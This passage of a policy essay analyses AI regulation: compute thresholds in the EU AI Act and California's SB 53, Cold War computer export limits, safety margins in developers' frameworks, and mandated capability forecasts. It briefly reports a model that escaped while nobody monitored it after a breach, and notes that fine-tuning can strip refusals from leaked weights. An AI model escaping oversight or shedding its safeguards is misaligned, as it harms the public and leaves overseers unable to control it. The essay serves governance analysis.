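The second premise has less evidence than the first. Heim and Koessler concede that more capable models can also be more accurate and harder to trick, which makes some failures less likely. They say no data shows whether this outweighs the added danger from misuse and heavier reliance. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well banks, hospitals and governments cope with attacks. Two models with the same training compute can therefore pose very different risks.

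Compute thresholds are particularly difficult to set for specialised models. Tools that predict protein structures, for instance, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, and their capabilities depend much more on the quality of the data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold made sense, because researchers had established few scaling laws for these tools and a great many developers could afford to exceed it.

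### What developers know before release

The third premise has held up best, but it depends on what counts as training. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, the main training run. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute at the time, and the largest increase they knew of, excluding a small robotics model, was 14%. They also thought it impractical to remeasure compute after every round of fine-tuning, much of which other companies do. Legislators chose broader definitions. The EU counts training compute cumulatively, and SB 53's total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

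Compute used for reinforcement learning made little difference to whether a law applied in 2024, but developers now use much more of it, so it can affect whether a model crosses a legal threshold. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, adding 1% for reinforcement learning leaves the model below the threshold in California's SB 53, while adding 14% takes it above. The developer may not decide how much reinforcement learning to do until it sees how well the model responds, which could be shortly before release. SB 53 partly addresses this by covering developers from when they start training a model that is meant to exceed the threshold.

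Developers of closed models often do not publish their training compute, so much of the public discussion about which models exceed a threshold relies on estimates.

### Whether the number should go up or down

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and those models keep using more compute. Heim and Koessler read this definition as referring to a moving set of models, which means that the threshold should rise with them. Legislators would be right to lower the threshold every year to keep pace with efficiency if the aim were instead to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

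Tracking the most advanced models and tracking a fixed level of capability lead to very different thresholds. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. After three years of that growth, a threshold for the most advanced models would rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Over the same period, a threshold that followed the original capability would fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP if efficiency improved threefold a year. The first figure is about 1,700 times the second. Article 51 does not settle which aim to follow, since it gives algorithmic improvements as a reason for changing the threshold, which would lower it, and asks that the threshold reflect the state of the art, which would raise it.

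As a compromise, a threshold can count effective compute, which adjusts for the efficiency of training methods. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2023, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 counts as 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk but much harder to measure, because a regulator would need to know how efficient each developer's methods are, and developers guard that information closely.

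### How many models will cross

The thresholds covered few models when legislators chose them. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found one model on the EU market whose developer had officially reported more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a handful that analysts estimated to be above that threshold. No developer had officially reported a model at 10²⁶. By October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts estimated that a few models had passed 10²⁶.

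Forecasts suggest that both groups will grow quickly. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. For 10²⁶, Mondaq cites a projection by unnamed analysts of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, a rate that nearly doubles the number every year. These projections assume that developers keep training larger models. A longer shift towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning would slow this growth without making the models safer.

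Whether 200 models is too many again depends on the aim. A regulator that wants to watch the most advanced systems would spend most of its time on models several years behind them, but one concerned with a fixed level of danger would have good reason to keep all 200. An ability that was dangerous in 2026 may still be dangerous in 2030. California's revenue test spares smaller companies the heaviest duties, but revenue is a poor measure of what a company's model can do. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

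### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. EU law already uses a similar filter for online platforms. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

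Using a threshold as a filter answers the complaint that it catches harmless models well, but does much less about the dangerous models it misses. Suppose 40 of 300 models exceed the threshold and 10 of the 300 have a dangerous ability, 8 above the threshold and 2 below it. Developers of the 32 harmless models above the threshold have to do some testing, after which the regulator can relax the requirements. Nobody has to test the two dangerous models below it. If better training methods then let three more developers reach the same ability with too little compute to exceed the threshold, the number of dangerous models missed rises from two to five, and the regulator can't detect the increase from the filter's results.

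The defence also relied on predictions that are now two years old. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought post-training enhancements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute growth. Reasoning models reached the market within months, and GPT-5 followed a year later. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 were still probably both above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's filter would have caught both. Their ranking within the filtered group had changed, but that matters less if tests determine which safeguards apply. Such a change is a bigger problem under California's higher threshold, because a strong new model could fall just below it.

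Legislators also differ in how far they use the threshold only as a filter. In California, crossing it mainly brings duties to publish and report, while in the EU it also brings duties to reduce risks and secure the model, unless the provider shows that its model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler hoped that codes of practice would match safeguards to test results. They also insist that most AI rules should not depend on compute, and that problems such as discrimination in hiring or public services belong in rules about use. By that standard, a threshold can miss a benefits agent built on a small model without failing, as long as other rules cover that agent.

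### Powers to change the number

Even supporters of compute thresholds want a way to update them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends pairing any threshold with a mechanism for updating it, as does *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the governor before SB 53. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the California report favoured thresholds that also account for a model's capabilities and number of commercial users.

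Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, to which Parliament and the Council can object. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the number of users. Designation suits a distilled model well because the Commission does not have to find a new threshold that fits every other model, but someone must first notice that the small model is unusually capable.

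There is no public sign that the Commission had used either power by late 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. EU legislators amended other parts of the Act in July but did not change the compute threshold.

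California's mechanism is weaker. An early version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and instead required the Department of Technology to recommend changes. It must do so every year, starting on or before 1 January 2027, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) cites this as evidence that the law "is designed to evolve", but only the legislature can change the definitions. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. An amendment that followed the same calendar after the first recommendations would apply from January 2028. By then, a given capability might need only a third of the compute it needed when the department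 wrote its report.

By early December 2026, the department's first deadline had not yet passed and the legislature had not changed the threshold. A separate panel appointed by the governor published recommendations in November, but none had become law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals for independent audits, emergency shutdowns and faster incident reports, but no change to 10²⁶. The panel also proposed requiring developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes a power to cap that amount. A cap would limit what a company does with its computers, so it would not depend on training compute as a measure of a finished model's capability.

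In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They describe an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may lock in a poor policy and acting late may leave people exposed. The law is meant to ease that dilemma by requiring companies to disclose evidence. With a compute threshold, however, the evidence comes from models above the threshold, and the department also needs to know what models below it can do. It could commission tests of a few small models each year, including distilled ones, before making its recommendations.

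Some governments keep the compute threshold out of legislation. South Korea sets its threshold by presidential decree, which the government can amend without a new act. In the United States, a recent executive order set up a voluntary scheme for advanced models and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much compute brings a model within it, according to Mondaq. This lets officials change the threshold quickly, but it leaves developers less certain which rules will apply to a model they have already begun to train.

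### What happened to limits on fast computers

The United States has tried before to regulate computers by setting numerical limits on their speed. During the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and sorted countries into tiers, with Russia and China in Tier 3. Until 1993, it classed a machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. By January 1996, the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 was 7,000 MTOPS.

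That limit lasted three and a half years, until the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised it. The government also promised to review its policy every six months. Federal Register (2000) and *High Performance Computer Export* record the later increases.

| Date | Tier 3 limit, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 |
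| Before October 2000 | 20,000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |

The government raised the limit four times in about eighteen months, to twelve times its 1996 level, because ordinary products had caught up with it. In *H200*, Lewis recalls a 1999 advertisement in which tanks surround a "dangerous" Mac. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) raised a separate limit, the general control level for computers, from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

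MTOPS had become a poor way to rank computers, so raising the threshold did not solve the problem. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) attributes this to changes in chip and computer design. Buyers could also connect many ordinary computers into a powerful cluster. The government adopted a new formula in 2006. Distillation and reinforcement learning create a similar problem for training compute, which would still rank some models in the wrong order even if the threshold were revised.

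Critics also complained that the government had not adequately explained to Congress what the last several changes to the limit meant for national security (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Raising a limit because the market has moved may be practical, but it does not show that the newly permitted computers are harmless. The Commission would face the same objection if it raised the EU's threshold only because too many models had crossed it.

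The most useful part of this history for AI may be how researchers justified the limits. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a Stanford study found that important national-security uses of computers began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and that controlling slower ones would cost too much and become increasingly ineffective. An export limit therefore made sense only while machines with important military uses were still rare enough to control.

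The same test applies to a compute threshold. Suppose a regulator can track every developer that spends at least $1 million on a training run, but not everyone who spends less. A capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, on Heim and Koessler's figures. They also cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. With efficiency also improving threefold a year, the cost of that capability falls more than fourfold every year. It drops below $1 million after about 16 months and below $100,000 after three years. Once the cost is below $1 million, a threshold low enough to catch the capability would cover more developers than the regulator could track.

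Export officials in that position could stop controlling the slower machines, since a licence served little purpose once foreign buyers could get similar computers elsewhere. An AI regulator has less freedom to drop its controls, because a capability that helps people attack a hospital's network does more harm when more people have it. The compute threshold can still give early notice of new capabilities at the largest developers. In this example, the hospital would need to act on that notice within the 16 months and repair the weaknesses that the first models found.

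## Safety margins for systems stronger than the one tested

Developers can use a compute threshold to decide which models to test, but a test measures a model only as it is on that day, with the tools and prompts the testers used. After the test, the developer adds tools, customers raise the reasoning effort, and somebody finds a way around a filter. A safety margin is a deliberate gap between what a requirement allows and the point at which its drafters expect harm. It is meant to keep the requirement adequate as such changes happen.

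Suppose breaking into a hospital's network takes ten steps, and a committee expects serious harm once an agent can complete all ten without help. The committee requires stronger safeguards for any agent that can complete seven. Seven steps is the threshold, where the developer's duties change, and the remaining three are the margin. The testers also assume that an intruder has the best tools on the market and has removed the model's refusals. This worst-case assumption covers today's strongest attacker, and the margin allows for the tools attackers will have next year.

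### Why a test result ages

The safety and security chapter of the European code of practice makes a margin part of the decision to release a model. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask each signatory to define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory then judges whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties of" three things:

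| What is uncertain, in the code's words | The code's examples |
|---|---|
| "systemic risk sources" | "capability improvements after the time of assessment" |
| "systemic risk assessments" | "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments" |
| "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations" | "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" |

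The first row covers a model that improves after the test. For example, two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games without any new training. Testers can allow for part of this by running the model at high reasoning effort, and signatories are asked in the code's recitals to consider the computing resources available when the model runs. But testers cannot run the model with scaffolds written after the test.

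Under-elicitation means that testers failed to draw out an ability the model already had. Anthropic's policy updates page (2026) records that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that the scores were badly wrong. Still, such a result is out of date as soon as it is published, because any customer who uses those techniques has a stronger system than the one tested. The code's other example, historical accuracy, could be used to estimate the error. If a developer retested its last five models after a year and found up to twice the original ability, its next margin should cover at least a doubling.

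Safeguards can weaken while the model stays the same. Anthropic (2023) warned in its first safety policy that fine-tuning could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost. A safety margin that relies on those refusals disappears if the weights leak. A safeguard may also not be running. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

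The code gives no number for the margin. METR (2025) also asks for "appropriate safety margins" in its template for company frameworks, which is based partly on the code. However, before releasing a model, signatories to the code must give the AI Office details of the margins they used and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. If they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they must deal with it before going ahead.

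### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic once specified a numerical safety margin. Its 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and committed the company to pause training if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. The policy measured the distance to the next level in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of real concern, and it planned to repeat them after every fourfold increase.

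The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. A model just below the warning line at one test could be almost four times above it at the next, which leaves:

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

The last factor of 1.5 gave testers time to work while training continued. If a training run adds effective compute at a steady rate and would reach the dangerous level on day 90, it crosses the warning line on day 15. In the worst case the next test starts on day 60, so the testers have 30 days. Across generations of models, the buffer covers less than nine months of progress, assuming training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold.

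Training compute did not capture improvements made after training, so Anthropic also tested its models every three months, regardless of how much compute had been added. It counted a model as dangerous if known techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training could make it dangerous. Only techniques unknown at the time of the test could then use up the buffer, a sixfold increase in training compute, but one might be enough, since some enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were worth much more than that.

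| Anthropic's policy | Margin | When to assess again |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Sixfold in effective compute | After a fourfold increase, and every three months |
| October 2024 | No fixed size; informal forecasts | After a fourfold increase, or six months of enhancements |
| May 2025 | No fixed size; headroom for later modification or theft | As in 2024 |
| July 2026 | No fixed size; a strong argument that the risk is contained | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models |

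Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer after just over a year. It disclosed then that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because no available technique could predict a buffer with confidence. It lengthened the three-month interval between tests because frequent testing left too little time to improve them, and one round had still finished three days late.

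Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic first did this with Claude Opus 4, which it released with stronger safeguards against help with weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. A rule like this widens the margin when the evidence is weaker, without anyone having to choose a number. It becomes harder to apply as models approach several thresholds at once. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, and said its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

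Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces fixed lists of future safeguards with arguments. For each dangerous capability, it recommends that developers make a strong case that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic publishes its own reasoning in Risk Reports, which can address a new scaffold or a stolen model. A safety margin defined as a multiple of compute handles these cases badly. But outsiders with the data could have caught Anthropic breaking the sixfold compute rule, and it is much harder to show that an argument was too weak.

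Anthropic has also changed the commitment behind the margin. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the company promised in its first policy to pause if safeguards fell behind. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. It may still pause at other times. It has signed the European code, though, so it still has to describe a margin to the AI Office for the models the code covers.

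### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The second version, from 2025, relies on capability thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, sets risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

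OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how much notice this approach can give. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks as one reason to strengthen safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. Acting on uncertain evidence gained OpenAI a few weeks, but Astra already existed by then. The sixfold buffer was meant to give a warning before there was a model with the dangerous ability.

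Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By the arithmetic above, a sixfold interval needs a buffer larger than six. The February 2025 version instead set an "alert threshold", a test result indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks that spring. Google judged the model was still below the dangerous level, and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. This approach is close to Anthropic's original idea, but the people who design the tests decide the size of the gap.

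### Key lengths, a margin that can be calculated

Cryptographers have a better-developed version of the same device. An encryption key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one after another, so each extra bit doubles the work. If attackers' computing power doubles every d years, protecting data for t years takes:

extra bits = t / d

If attackers' power doubles every 18 months, it grows about 10,000-fold in 20 years. Protection for that period needs 20 / 1.5 ≈ 13.3 extra bits, because each bit doubles the length of the attackers' task.

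Blaze, Diffie and colleagues applied this reasoning in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996). They estimated that an intelligence agency spending $300 million on custom chips could find a 56-bit key, the length used by the American government's standard cipher (DES), in 12 seconds. They recommended at least 75 bits for protection at the time and 90 bits for protection over the next 20 years. On their figures, the agency would have needed 12 × 2¹⁹ seconds, or about 73 days, to find a 75-bit key. After 20 years of growth in computing power, the same budget would find that key in about ten minutes, but a 90-bit key would still take about 230 days.

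Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), separated the assumptions so that readers could change them. They took DES as adequate in 1982, assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, and added a doubling of attackers' budgets every ten years. For a year y, the key needs:

bits = 56 + (y − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10)

This formula adds 15.3 bits every 20 years, almost the same as the 15 that Blaze and colleagues added, so the two groups agreed about how fast the danger would grow. But they planned for different attackers. For 1996, the formula gives 67 bits instead of Blaze and colleagues' 75, a 256-fold difference in the attacker's work.

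Attackers can also find better methods, which makes RSA, a system that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a closer comparison for AI. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that better factoring methods would halve the work every 18 months, in addition to growth in hardware and budgets. Together, these trends would make attackers more than 400 million times more effective over 20 years. Lenstra and Verheul recommended 1,881-bit RSA keys for 2020. By early that year, the longest RSA key publicly broken had 829 bits, though intelligence agencies may have secretly broken longer ones. A large quantum computer would invalidate the calculation, so post-quantum standards change the method instead of lengthening the key.

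Standards now state how long a security margin will be accepted. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020) accepts a strength of 112 bits for newly applied protection until the end of 2030 and requires at least 128 bits after that. In encryption, a much larger margin takes little extra computation. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES, the successor to DES, takes about 40% more calculation and makes a search of all the keys 2¹²⁸ times longer.

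### What AI capability lacks

Bits measure how much work an attacker must do to find the key. Effective compute can also be counted in doublings, and Anthropic's buffer comes to 2.6 of them, but it measures how much went into the model. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a given model from a ten-step break-in. In the hospital example, models might master the eighth step within a month of the seventh and then fail at the ninth for two years, so the length of a three-step margin is unknown.

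AI developers also have no equivalent of the 12 seconds. The time and money needed for an attack with a model depend on the attacker's skill, the other tools available and the state of the hospital's defences. Testers can measure both in a narrow case by paying people to break into a simulated network with and without the model and recording what they spend. The code lists such human uplift studies among its methods. A series of them could show how fast the time and money needed for one type of attack are falling, and a calculation like Lenstra and Verheul's needs that rate. Lenstra and Verheul had decades of published factoring results, but there is no comparable record for AI yet.

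People can count the harm from some high-impact uses, so those uses have a unit for measuring a safety margin. In the earlier benefits example, a committee that foresaw the change from tool to agent would have needed a fortyfold margin on its 1% error limit, which few products could meet. The committee would probably do better to keep the 1% limit for offices that decide no more than 100,000 claims a year and whose staff miss no more than a tenth of the errors, and to set a stricter limit for all others.

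### Harmless systems and arbitrary numbers

The most common complaint about margins is that they burden systems that would never have hurt anyone, which they do by design. A sixfold buffer covers every model from roughly the nine months before the first dangerous one. Patients may wait longer for a useful medical model, and developers pay for safeguards they turn out not to need. The Next Web estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring takes roughly 20% more computing. If that applied to an entire $70 million training run, it would cost $14 million.

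The burden depends mostly on what the developer has to do when a model enters the margin. Google responded to its alert with more testing, which is far less burdensome than a pause. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to stop training after a warning if the safeguards were not ready, but it could build new tests and continue if it found the old ones too cautious. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and it lets small companies write shorter reports. OpenAI requires the new monitoring only for its most capable training runs.

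Competition makes the objection harder to answer. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others press on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. Both positions are understandable, but they mean that a voluntary margin is most likely to shrink when several companies are close to a dangerous capability, which is when it matters most. That is a good reason to put margins in rules that bind all the leading developers.

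Critics also call the size of any margin arbitrary, and for AI capability they are largely right. Anthropic had a reason for choosing a number above four, but no evidence that its tests gave a warning at a distance of six. But omitting the margin sets it at zero, which is correct only if the test found everything, the model never improves and the safeguards never fail. Cryptographers could not agree on a starting point either, but their recommendations were useful because they published their assumptions and other people could correct them.

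The AI Office could make safety margins less arbitrary, because signatories must send it their margins and test results with each new model. It could have the same models retested a year later with the best tools then available, work out how far the original results fell short of the new ones, and publish the typical gap without naming any company.

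## Requiring developers to forecast their own models

A regulator can better judge the size of a safety margin if it knows when developers expect to use up that margin. Developers are the obvious source for this estimate because they know what they are training and how their unreleased models perform. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European code of practice agree to provide such estimates.

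### What signatories have to estimate

For each systemic risk for which a company has defined tiers, Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the code requires it to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. In Samwald and colleagues' wording, the estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may also draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other developers.

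The August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, defined one cyber tier as a 50% success rate on tasks that take a median expert eight hours. Suppose a developer's model has just reached that tier, and the developer sets its next tier at 32 hours, two doublings away. At the fastest and slowest of METR's growth rates for software tasks, two doublings take 177 or 393 days, so the developer could forecast reaching the next tier in six to thirteen months. It would have to state its assumptions that cyber skills grow as fast as software skills and that no new training method arrives. It would also need tests long enough to measure performance on 32-hour tasks reliably.

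Forecasting has a smaller role in two other parts of the code. Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather information that does not depend on their own model. Forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, compute, data and energy use are one of several suggested methods, so a company could do a literature review instead. In recital (g), signatories recognise that they should consider the extrapolation of adoption rates and development trajectories when they identify risks. But a recital only guides how people interpret the commitments, so it would be hard to penalise a company solely for ignoring this one.

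The main weakness of Measure 1.1(2)(c) is that each company writes its own tiers. A developer that sets its next tier very high can honestly forecast that it won't reach that tier for a long time, even as its models become much more dangerous before then. The AI Office can at least see this happening, because signatories must give it unredacted access to their frameworks within five business days of confirming them. But it may not have long to react, because a company can confirm its framework as late as two weeks before it puts a model on the market, so the estimates could arrive only a week before the release.

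### What developers have published

Public documents contain little that matches the code's wording. METR's template has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers but has no separate section for timelines. When OpenAI announced the framework, it described it as an explanation of how its practices fit the code and California's law, with the older *Preparedness Framework* still the foundation.

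Other statements about future capability are vaguer or look only a short way ahead. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), Anthropic's policy at the time provided for informal predictions of whether a model was likely to cross a threshold before the next round of tests. The table lists this alongside the code's requirement, Google DeepMind's alert threshold and OpenAI's warning about Astra.

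| Statement | What it estimates | How far ahead | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code's requirement | When a company will exceed its highest tier so far | No limit | Dates or probabilities, with assumptions |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced | Whether a model is likely to cross a threshold | Until the next tests | Informal prediction |
| Google DeepMind's alert threshold | Whether a model may reach a dangerous level | Until the next tests | Test result |
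| OpenAI on Astra, August 2026 | Whether an existing model might be at the Critical level | A few weeks, as it turned out | Preliminary evidence |

Only the first row would help a hospital that needs a year to replace its old software. The other three could still be useful inside a company that has to decide this month whether to continue a training run.

The lack of public estimates is partly a matter of timing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares company frameworks with the code, but the versions it lists for Anthropic and OpenAI date from May and April 2025, before the code was published in July. Confidentiality also plays a part. METR's template provides for public summaries of frameworks only "as necessary", so a company may have sent the AI Office a careful distribution of dates without publishing it. The lack of public estimates therefore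 does not prove that companies have ignored the measure, but it prevents researchers from checking their forecasts and standards committees from using them.

### Pooling the answers

Signatories have set up the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. At its meeting on 27 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave an introduction, and the taskforce considered asking signatories questions twice a year, then pooling and anonymising the answers. Several points were left unresolved, and the AI Office promised to propose an approach.

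There was no public sign of that approach by late November. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the Taskforce discussed monitoring after release, copyright, and clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when competitors do. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) and *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) both cover the discussion, and neither mentions forecasting.

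Forecasts can be pooled only if everyone is answering the same question. The estimates under Measure 1.1(2)(c) do not meet this condition, because one company's next tier may not match another's. Even a shared test may not be enough if companies run it differently. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

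The question should also be about the whole industry. Suppose the AI Office asks five companies how likely each is to have, by the end of 2027, a model that can complete all ten steps of a break-in to a simulated hospital network. They answer 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The mean is 40%, but this is not the chance that such a model will exist. If the companies' chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

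1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 93%

If they all depend on the same breakthrough, the probability could be as low as 60%. Either way, a hospital that prepared for a 40% risk would be badly misinformed.

Suppose the AI Office instead asks whether any developer will have such a model by that date. The companies' honest answers are 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 70%. The office can pool them by taking the mean (the total divided by five) or the median (the middle answer). The table shows how a change in one company's answer affects each result.

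| Answers (%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 40, 50, 55, 60, 70 | 55 | 55 |
| The lowest company says 5 instead of 40 | 48 | 55 |
| The highest company says 5 instead of 70 | 42 | 50 |
| The highest company has seen new test results and honestly says 95 | 60 | 55 |

A false answer moves the mean by a fifth of the gap between that answer and the company's real estimate, however extreme the answer is. The median moves only if the false answer is on the other side of it from the real estimate, and then only as far as the next answer. With only five companies, though, two false answers can still shift the median considerably. If the two companies with the highest estimates both say 5%, the median falls to 40%.

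The last row is a reason not to rely on the median alone. A company that has just watched its new model complete nine of the ten steps knows something the others don't, and regulators ask developers for forecasts to learn such things. Yet the median is the same with its answer of 95% as with the earlier 70%. The AI Office would do better to publish the range with the median and to ask privately about any answer far from the rest.

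Anonymity also gives less protection in a group this small. A company that answered 70% and sees a published mean of 55% can work out that the other four averaged about 51%. If it learns that its rivals expect a breakthrough soon, it may speed up its own work. It might also use the forecast to justify relaxing its safeguards. According to CADE, the AI Office said at the July meeting that companies should use clauses of that kind only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Office could reduce both problems by publishing the median and a rounded range some weeks after it receives the answers.

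### How much developers know

The case for requiring developers to forecast assumes that they can foresee their own models' abilities, which there are good reasons to doubt. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), describes new capabilities as often difficult to predict, "even for developers". Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that any advance estimate of a model's properties is a guess, however well informed. Anthropic's experience with its sixfold buffer supports their argument.

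Developers do know some things that nobody else does. It helps to split the forecast in two:

P(tier exceeded by June) = P(model finished by June) × P(finished model exceeds the tier)

For simplicity, this calculation ignores the chance that an existing model exceeds the tier after an enhancement. A developer can estimate the first factor well because it has booked the computers and hired the staff. Suppose it puts that factor at 90%. It may have little idea about the second and put it anywhere from 30% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a probability between 27% and 54%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second factor, which an outside expert who had seen the early test results might estimate nearly as well.

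This split suggests a better requirement than a single date. A developer could report its training schedule and early test results separately from its judgment of what the finished model will be able to do. If the forecast proves wrong, the AI Office could see whether training slipped or the developer misjudged the model. Collman and colleagues' objection is a reason not to treat the forecast as a safe date, but a regulator can still plan around a wide range if it knows the range is wide.

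### Why a developer might shade its answer

A developer that foresees a dangerous capability still has reasons to forecast a later date than it believes. Under METR's template, a company needs strong protection against weight theft before it develops a model that reaches the cyber tier. If it forecasts reaching that tier in six months, it has to start paying for that protection now. If it forecasts two years, it can postpone the cost and will face fewer questions from the AI Office.

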